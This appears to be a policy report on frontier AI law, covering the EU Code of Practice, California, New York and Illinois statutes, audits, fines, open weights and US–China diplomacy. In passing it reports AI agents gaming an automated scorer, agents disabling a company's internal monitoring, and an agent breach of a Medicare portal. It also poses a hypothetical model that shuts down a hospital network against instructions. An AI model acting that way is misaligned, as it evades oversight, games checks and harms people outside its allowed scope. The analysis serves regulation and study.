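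Transformer reports that some members of Congress have also considered moving CAISSI from the Commerce Department to the departments of Energy, State or War. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a profitable product. The Energy Department has national security experience and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department would bring more money and expertise, but it also wants to use the models, so moving CAISSI there would worsen the overlap between testing and attacking.

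A law could give CAISSI's director a fixed term, but that might not protect the director from being dismissed early. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing the single head of a powerful agency. If CAISSI gained real powers over companies, the same reasoning would probably apply to its director.

A duty to publish might be more reliable. Congress could require CAISI to publish each assessment within 60 days, without the details that would help an attacker, and require the government to explain in writing any restriction it places on a model. A president could still replace the director, but people would notice if the reports stopped, and a company could use the written explanation to challenge a restriction in court.

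## What the laws require and how they are enforced

Four laws already place safety duties on the developers of the most capable models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The three state laws are very similar. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble SB 53, which they did in March 2026. Illinois followed the same approach in July.

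The California entries in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. For Illinois, the incident deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the penalties and start dates come from a law firm briefing, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

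| Law | Who it covers | What they must publish | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audit | Largest penalty | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A summary of the training data | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Not in the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025, fines 2 August 2026 |
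| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
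| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Framework, model reports and audit results | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. Its government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but UK AISI still depends on companies' consent.

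### What SB 53 asks of a company

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights, decides whether to release a model and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company decides its own approach to each topic. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

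With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must explain what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

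SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Employees may be the most likely to expose a breach. If staff who manage the risk of serious incidents report a danger, their company can't punish them for it. They can sue over retaliation themselves, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and give them monthly updates on their report. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

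Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must report serious incidents too, and publish a few basic facts about each new frontier model. But the penalty clauses in the California and New York laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer could ignore these duties without risking a fine under either clause.

New York handles funding better by making large developers pay the new office's running costs. These developers can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day.

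### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out safety duties in general terms. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how to do this, written by thirteen independent experts with input from nearly 1,000 participants. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way.

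Under the Code's safety chapter, a company examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It writes down in advance how much risk it will accept, estimates the model's risk, and adds safeguards until the estimate is within that limit. It should release the model only after that. Companies still choose their own limits, but they can't quietly raise them just before a launch.

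The Code also requires companies to use outside evaluators. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Commission has suggested that it may watch companies that have not signed the Code more closely.

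The AI Office receives far more information than the public does. Companies that follow the Code send it their full frameworks and model reports, but need to publish summaries only when a model may be riskier than those already on the European market. California's SB 53 takes almost the opposite approach. Outside researchers would learn more from the documents it makes public, but it gives officials less to examine than the Code gives European officials, who have the power to withdraw a model.

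### One incident under both systems

Suppose a French hospital uses a Californian company's frontier model to manage its computer network. Contrary to its instructions, the model shuts down part of the network, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. The company discovers the model's role on 1 March 2027.

Under SB 53:

1. If more people are in immediate danger, the company has until 2 March to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.
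2. By 16 March it reports to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 counts a loss of control that causes death as a "critical safety incident", and its text doesn't limit the duty to incidents in California.
3. The office reviews the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The public can't obtain it, and sees only an anonymised yearly summary of all incidents.
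4. If the company reported late, misled people or broke its own framework, the Attorney General can sue. A court then sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to how serious it was.

Under the EU regime, if the company has signed the Code:

1. By 11 March it sends the AI Office a first report, since the Code allows ten days when someone has died.
2. It sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.
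3. The AI Office can demand documents. If they don't settle the matter, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so.
4. The Commission can order the company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the Commission thinks the company broke the Act deliberately or carelessly, it sends its preliminary findings and hears the company's reply. It can then impose a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

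New York and Illinois would both want a report by about 4 March.

A company that did everything SB 53 requires would pay no penalty under it, even though a patient had died. The patient's family could still sue under ordinary law. The Commission could ask whether the company had done enough to prevent the death, and could take the model off the market while it investigated. California's Attorney General can't do this under SB 53.

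The company could also dispute the first step. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the company's lawyers might say the hospital had set the model up badly.

### Serious incidents that may not count

The attack on Hugging Face might not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definition covers four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
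- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack injured nobody, so only the deception part of the definition could apply. But the agents mostly tried to fool an automated scorer, and they did it during a hacking test, which gives a company two arguments for not reporting the attack. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal seems even less likely to meet the definition. The agents that disabled OpenAI's internal monitoring come closest, though a lawyer could still dispute how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe.

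California legislators deliberately chose this narrow definition, limiting some of its categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. New York copied the definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped in these cases either. Reports also do not go to the victim, so even if the Medicare breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to tell an office in California, not Services Australia.

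Expanding the list to include unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers, with a duty to warn that organisation, would fix both problems. This would probably help more than a shorter deadline.

### Could the fines change behaviour?

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, the EU ceiling of 3% is $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The largest single state penalty, $3 million, is about 24 minutes of revenue. (The Commission would use the company's actual turnover in the previous financial year, which could be quite different. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.)

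If a New York court found 100 violations at once, the penalties could total $298 million, less than half a percent of Anthropic's $65 billion revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that legislators cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million in earlier drafts to $1 million and $3 million. Even $30 million would be about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

Whether a fine deters a company also depends on the cost of complying. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance of paying the maximum fine if it breaks a rule. The expected fine is $300,000 in New York and $195 million in the EU. Reporting an incident might take $20,000 of staff time, so either fine is large enough to make reporting worthwhile. Delaying a model by a month to finish its safety tests might cost $200 million. The New York fine is too small to affect that decision, but the expected EU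 fine exceeds the cost of the delay if the chance of paying it is above about 10%.

State penalties may therefore be enough to make companies publish documents and report incidents, especially since breaking the law would also embarrass them. They are far too small to make a company hold back a valuable product. The maximum EU fine could do that if companies expected the Commission to impose anything close to it. The power to withdraw a model is probably a stronger threat, because a company could lose its European sales for months.

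### Private auditors under state supervision

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires yearly outside audits of frontier developers. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must have access to the material it needs, including unredacted versions of what the company published.

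The auditor checks whether the company meets the law's framework requirements. The company picks the auditor, as it does under the Accord. Unlike the Accord, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes duties to publish audit results.

Two California bills from 2025 would have the state supervise the auditors. In the original version of SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, the Attorney General would approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would first explain how it planned to test models, and could lose its approval if it did the job badly. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that earned it would get some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

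As first drafted, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence, and would let the public report auditors for misconduct. It wouldn't by itself require any company to have an audit.

This division of work suits a government with few experts, because supervising five auditors is easier than testing every model. The state would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. SB 813's original version could create a similar incentive for leniency, since a developer would want the certificate mainly for protection in court and might look for the least demanding certifier.

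If a certified model helped someone start an epidemic, that protection could also make it harder for the victims to get compensation from its developer. AB 1405 avoids this problem and would fit well with a compulsory audit like Illinois's.

### Inquiries, lawsuits and sanctions

By early December 2026 no authority appears to have fined a company under any of the four laws. Two of them don't start until January, and the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August.

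Several authorities have opened inquiries or made threats, which are much weaker than sanctions. The Commission's first step against a model provider is usually a request for information. The Commission can fine a company for a false answer, but the request doesn't mean the company has done anything wrong. An inquiry still takes up a company's time and adds to its legal fees, and it may uncover evidence for a later case.

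An official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, which forbids companies to deceive the public. It already applies this law to companies' claims about their AI products, including safety claims, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. A company might therefore face legal consequences for a false safety promise, even if the promise was voluntary. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

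California's November lawsuit against OpenAI goes further than an inquiry. Bonta must prove his accusations, and he wants a court to order changes at the company. IBTimes UK describes it as a public nuisance case, which relies on much older law than SB 53. OpenAI will face no penalty unless it loses or settles.

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, it will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and recommend priorities. It will also advise on avoiding "burdensome regulation". Much of its purpose is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or bring charges, which the National Law Review expects will slow them down.

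President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is a separate body led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with three vice chairs or co-leaders from elsewhere in the government. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan reports that the force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. A working group under Clayton and Sean Cairncross will deal with the Accord.

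The force has told companies to report incidents promptly. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It would cover a wider range of incidents than SB 53 does, so it could be more useful than the state reports. But the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and without a law or rule it isn't clear what would happen to a company that didn't report an incident.

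The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most forceful American action of the year, relied on export law rather than any duty legislators had written for frontier AI.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary, which should give the first official figures on incidents. If the summary shows very few reports for a year as eventful as 2026, the most likely reason will be the narrow definition of an incident.

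### The fight over pre-emption

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call pre-emption. Congress can pre-empt the state AI laws by passing a statute, but the president can't do it by executive order alone.

Trump's December 2025 order therefore targeted state AI laws indirectly. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, which a new Justice Department task force could then challenge in court. The task force existed by January, but the National Law Review reported in May that the Commerce Department's review and related steps at the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission were still unfinished. The Justice Department's newer task force has now absorbed the January one.

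Without a federal statute, the government would have to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution. It could argue that California can't burden business in the rest of the country, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. It may have a stronger argument that the state is forcing companies to speak, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content.

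Supporters of pre-emption say that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model, which seems more accurate for frontier safety. All three laws have the same basic structure, so a company could largely satisfy them by writing one detailed framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours and having a yearly audit. The patchwork argument is much stronger for other AI laws, such as those on hiring and chatbots, where states differ more.

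California and New York have also prepared for a federal law. Their agencies may accept a report made under federal rules in place of a state report if the federal rules are at least as strict. A company would then follow one reporting system, without Congress having to override the state laws.

The greatest danger of pre-emption is that Congress might cancel the state laws and replace them with little or nothing. If Congress only banned state rules, the United States would be left relying on the Accord. A federal law that required reports within 72 hours, independent tests and fines in proportion to revenue would be better than the three state laws together.

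### Prospects in the new Congress

The outgoing Congress did not settle the question. On 29 September, the day the six companies signed the Accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill on reviewing advanced AI models. A bipartisan House package, the American Leadership in AI Act, combines more than twenty earlier proposals. The National Law Review notes that it leaves open the hardest points to agree on: pre-emption, liability and how far the requirements should be mandatory.

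Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 but will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a law needs President Trump's consent. The most plausible bargain would give Republicans and the industry a single national standard, and give Democrats mandatory testing and incident reports. It could still fail over how strict the standard should be, and some Republicans in the states also oppose pre-empting state laws.

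Congress can investigate without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to find out how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. The majorities are also likely to ask CAISSI what it has been evaluating and how its leadership changes have affected its independence. Companies that have so far chosen what to disclose may have to hand over internal records long before Congress passes a law about them.

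## Whether rules can reach open weights and foreign developers

California can sue OpenAI because the company has offices and customers in the state. Suing a developer in Beijing would be much harder, and SB 53 may not cover one at all. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of SB 53's threshold. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model seemed to have crossed it. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that prompted the industry letter in July, therefore appears to fall outside the laws of California, New York and Illinois, even if it is dangerous.

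Rules are harder to enforce on foreign developers, but even a Californian developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied its weights. A rule's effect therefore depends on whether it applies before or after the weights are released.

### From chips to a running model

| Stage | What a state can stop | Main cost | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sale or rental of advanced chips to foreign developers | Lost sales, and a reason for rivals to make their own chips | Deliveries already made, and more efficient training methods |
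| Training | Large training runs on its own territory | Slower research at home | Training abroad |
| Publication | Release of weights by developers under its jurisdiction | Less outside research and competition | Every copy already downloaded |
| Hosting | Downloads and paid access through companies it can regulate | Lost access for ordinary users | Private copies and foreign websites |
| Modification | Open sale of versions without safeguards | Burdens on honest developers who adapt models | Retraining in private |
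| Running | Rental of large amounts of computing power to suspicious customers | Identity checks and less privacy | Use on a person's own hardware |

The United States has put most of its effort into controlling access to chips. It imposed broad limits on sales to China in October 2022, then agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued a rule meant to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

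These limits hold back a developer at the frontier more than one behind it. As James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) said in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, advancing the frontier takes ever more computing power, but reaching any given level of ability takes less and less. Suppose an ability needs 10²⁶ operations today and better methods cut the requirement by two thirds every year. A developer that can run only 10²⁵ operations would reach it in about two years without buying more chips. It could get there sooner by training on the leader's outputs.

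Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic, partly because smugglers evade the controls. Even a temporary delay can still help prevent catastrophes, though, if people use the time to strengthen their defences.

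Computing power also limits who can run a large model after its release. A model with 2 trillion parameters (weights), stored at half a byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. Holding it takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it takes additional memory. Most people who want to use such a model will rent the hardware or pay a company to host it, and a state can require those companies to check their customers. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on hardware and hosting will become less effective as smaller models gain the same abilities.

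### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. It measures the lag as the time open models take to match a closed model's score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks, so it is more useful for judging the danger of cyberattacks but may not apply to biology.

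The American testing centre has reported similar or longer gaps. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the centre judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which the article describes as about six months older. Opus 4.6 was released in February and GLM-5.2 in June, only about four months apart, so part of the disagreement over the size of the gap comes from which dates are used.

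An average can also hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But a US–UK government analysis rated leading Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber skills (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

If the trend holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model gives everyone else some warning before it reaches open-weight models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. UK AISI's range suggests that an open-weight model with similar skills would arrive between the start of January and the start of April 2027.

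Defenders won't get all of that time. If they learn about the ability a month after launch, and software makers then need two months to find and fix the flaws it exposes, hospitals and water plants have between one and four months to install the fixes. A well-run company can do that, but a hospital whose scanner runs on ten-year-old software may have to replace the scanner. The lag is also much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

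The warning works only if somebody tests closed models promptly and tells defenders what they found. Supporters of open release therefore have a reason to want independent testing of closed models. They should also worry that an open model might gain a dangerous ability first, because then defenders would get no warning.

### Can the United States stop someone publishing weights?

US export law mostly exempts software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, so it does little to restrict open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May. Banning the publication of weights, or requiring a licence for it, would need a new rule and probably a new statute.

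A September draft of a Senate AI bill would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block releases is most valuable for open models, since the government can order a closed model offline after release.

Anyone who wanted to publish weights could challenge a ban as a violation of free speech under the First Amendment. Courts have considered similar challenges over software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than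 what it expressed.

Weights seem closer to the DVD program, since people don't read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. But researchers also publish weights to share their findings. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unlawful. Under similar rules for weights, an agency might have 60 days to test a model and would then have to convince a judge that publication was dangerous. Anthropic got no such hearing over the June letter against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

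A Chinese company abroad probably has no First Amendment rights, but American users do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask for communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. Americans could challenge a ban on downloading Kimi K3 on similar grounds.

Some members of Congress would rather compete. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a hostile editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a requirement to announce those risks regularly. The announcements could help a bank choose a safer model, but they won't deter someone who wants a model because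 it lacks safeguards.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust relief they have asked for if they promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give customers an alternative to Chinese models without requiring companies to publish their strongest models. The think tank admits that the range of models good enough to compete and safe enough to publish is narrow.

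### The EU's partial exemption

The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so the provider of an open model above the Act's computing threshold has the same safety duties as the provider of a closed one.

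The Act also covers any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based, so on paper it applies to Chinese developers that the American state laws don't cover. But collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult. A developer that wants to sell services to European businesses has more reason to comply than one that only uploads model weights.

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who retrains a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who do it generally don't take on those duties.

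### Safeguards that survive retraining

If nobody can supervise a downloaded model, the safeguards have to be built into it. CFG's *towards european open digital ecosystems* notes that users can remove ordinary safeguards with minimal effort. Researchers have tried training finished models to resist tampering, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes in an attacker's method could defeat two such defences.

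In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some on the full collection of text and others on a version without material that might help someone make a biological weapon. To filter the text, they flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a small AI model to choose which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

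The filtered models did far worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,000 long books. Earlier defences had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

This is the most promising technical result for open release, but it has several limits:

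- The models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in front of them, for example through a search tool.
- They were small. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn.
- The method suits knowledge that developers can separate from the rest. Hacking skill depends on a general understanding of software, so removing it would probably make the model a worse programmer.
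- 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. A well-funded attacker could collect more.

Filtering also does nothing about models that are already public, but a regulator could reasonably expect it from a developer that wants to publish a strong new model. This would fit the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) to base how openly a model is released on its demonstrated safety. For instance, a developer could publish a filtered model in full but limit a riskier one to approved researchers.

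### China's open models

Any rule on open weights that leaves out China will miss much of the market. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter in mid-2026. OpenRouter connects developers to many models, so the figure leaves out most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. But governments depend on Chinese models too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, builds on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

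According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 40 language model projects in an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China disclose how they are building their model. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, and four combine that with building their own from scratch. If publication of open-weight models stopped worldwide, these 23 projects, more than half of the 40, would lose a source of new models, though they could keep using the old ones.

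Chinese developers face rules at home. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. A 2025 technical standard lists 31 categories of risk. The researchers conclude that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Official guidance discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

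Webster thinks Beijing has allowed open releases because they bring Chinese companies users, investors and prestige, while undercutting expensive American services. Open release also suits companies that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, since the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are more likely to change officials' minds about open releases. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for better protection against loss of control.

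On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI technology. ChinaTalk explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models do.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, safety or use.

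Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final. Technology that is already public is exempt, which gives developers a reason to rush out new models before the rules take effect.

The Commerce Ministry's explanation of China's proposed AI export controls sounds like an American argument for controls. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a spokesperson warned that malicious groups could acquire AI that writes its own attack code. But the ministry also promised to support open source. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says exports of open-source AI could qualify for automatic licensing.

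*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from CNAS, called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's attitude. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, in The Indian Express, argues that Beijing mostly wants leverage, because a top-ten ranking identifies valuable models better than dangerous ones. Foreigners could also keep using the same models as an online service, which would make them depend on a Chinese provider.

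Whatever its motive, the draft shows that the Chinese government can restrict Chinese open weights before publication. It could block the release of the next Kimi model, while American officials could only make the model harder to train, host and run.

### Would strict rules only help rivals?

Opponents of national rules say the rules drive customers and development elsewhere. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that keeping legitimate foreign customers from American models will "redirect that demand toward competitors." The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives this some support. President Macron of France warned soon afterwards that a country able to turn off AI "from one day to the next" would also damage its own companies, and Z.ai published a model that same month that nobody could switch off.

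This is a good argument against sudden bans but a much weaker one against duties to test models and report incidents. Chinese models win customers mainly on price, as the Manhattan Institute observes, and repealing California's reporting deadline wouldn't make Claude noticeably cheaper. Chinese developers also face rules, with registration duties already in place and export licences proposed.

How much a rule shortens a developer's lead depends on whether the delays it causes add up from one model to the next. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese rival. A 30-day test before each release shortens that lead by one month, and the loss doesn't grow with later models because engineers can work on the next one during the test. If the company must instead wait two months before using each model to build its successor, and this adds two months to every generation, a rival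 that doesn't wait will catch up after three generations.

The real loss might be smaller, because a rival that learns from the leader's outputs would slow down too. Still, the objection that rules help rivals is partly valid for proposals to limit the speed of AI development. Those proposals need an international agreement much more than a testing law does.

### What the United States and China have agreed

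In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI. The channel could help if American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, because Beijing might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers.

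Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. The agreement also doesn't limit how anyone trains or publishes a model.

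A stricter deal seems unlikely soon. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But Bessent said before the November meeting that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release. That would be a sensible start because each side could learn something without trusting the other to keep a promise.

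### Could anyone verify a limit on training?

Neither government would accept a binding limit on training unless it could catch the other breaking it. Yonadav Shavit (2023) described one way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Advanced chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on.
2. Developers keep records that show how each training run produced those weights, and how much computation it used.
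3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the records. Governments also track who owns the chips, so that nobody can keep a secret supply.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%.

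The calculation assumes that the country declares all its chips and that nobody tampers with the snapshots. Smuggling makes the first assumption doubtful, and most chips in use today weren't built for this kind of inspection. Each country would also suspect the other's inspectors of stealing its secrets. A limit on large training runs wouldn't stop someone from retraining an open model on a few dozen chips.

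A promise not to publish certain models would be easier to check, because a government can see when weights appear on a public website. Secret training could continue, but the two countries would avoid giving a dangerous model to everyone. They would first have to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish and how to test for them. Neither government appears to have proposed such a limit.
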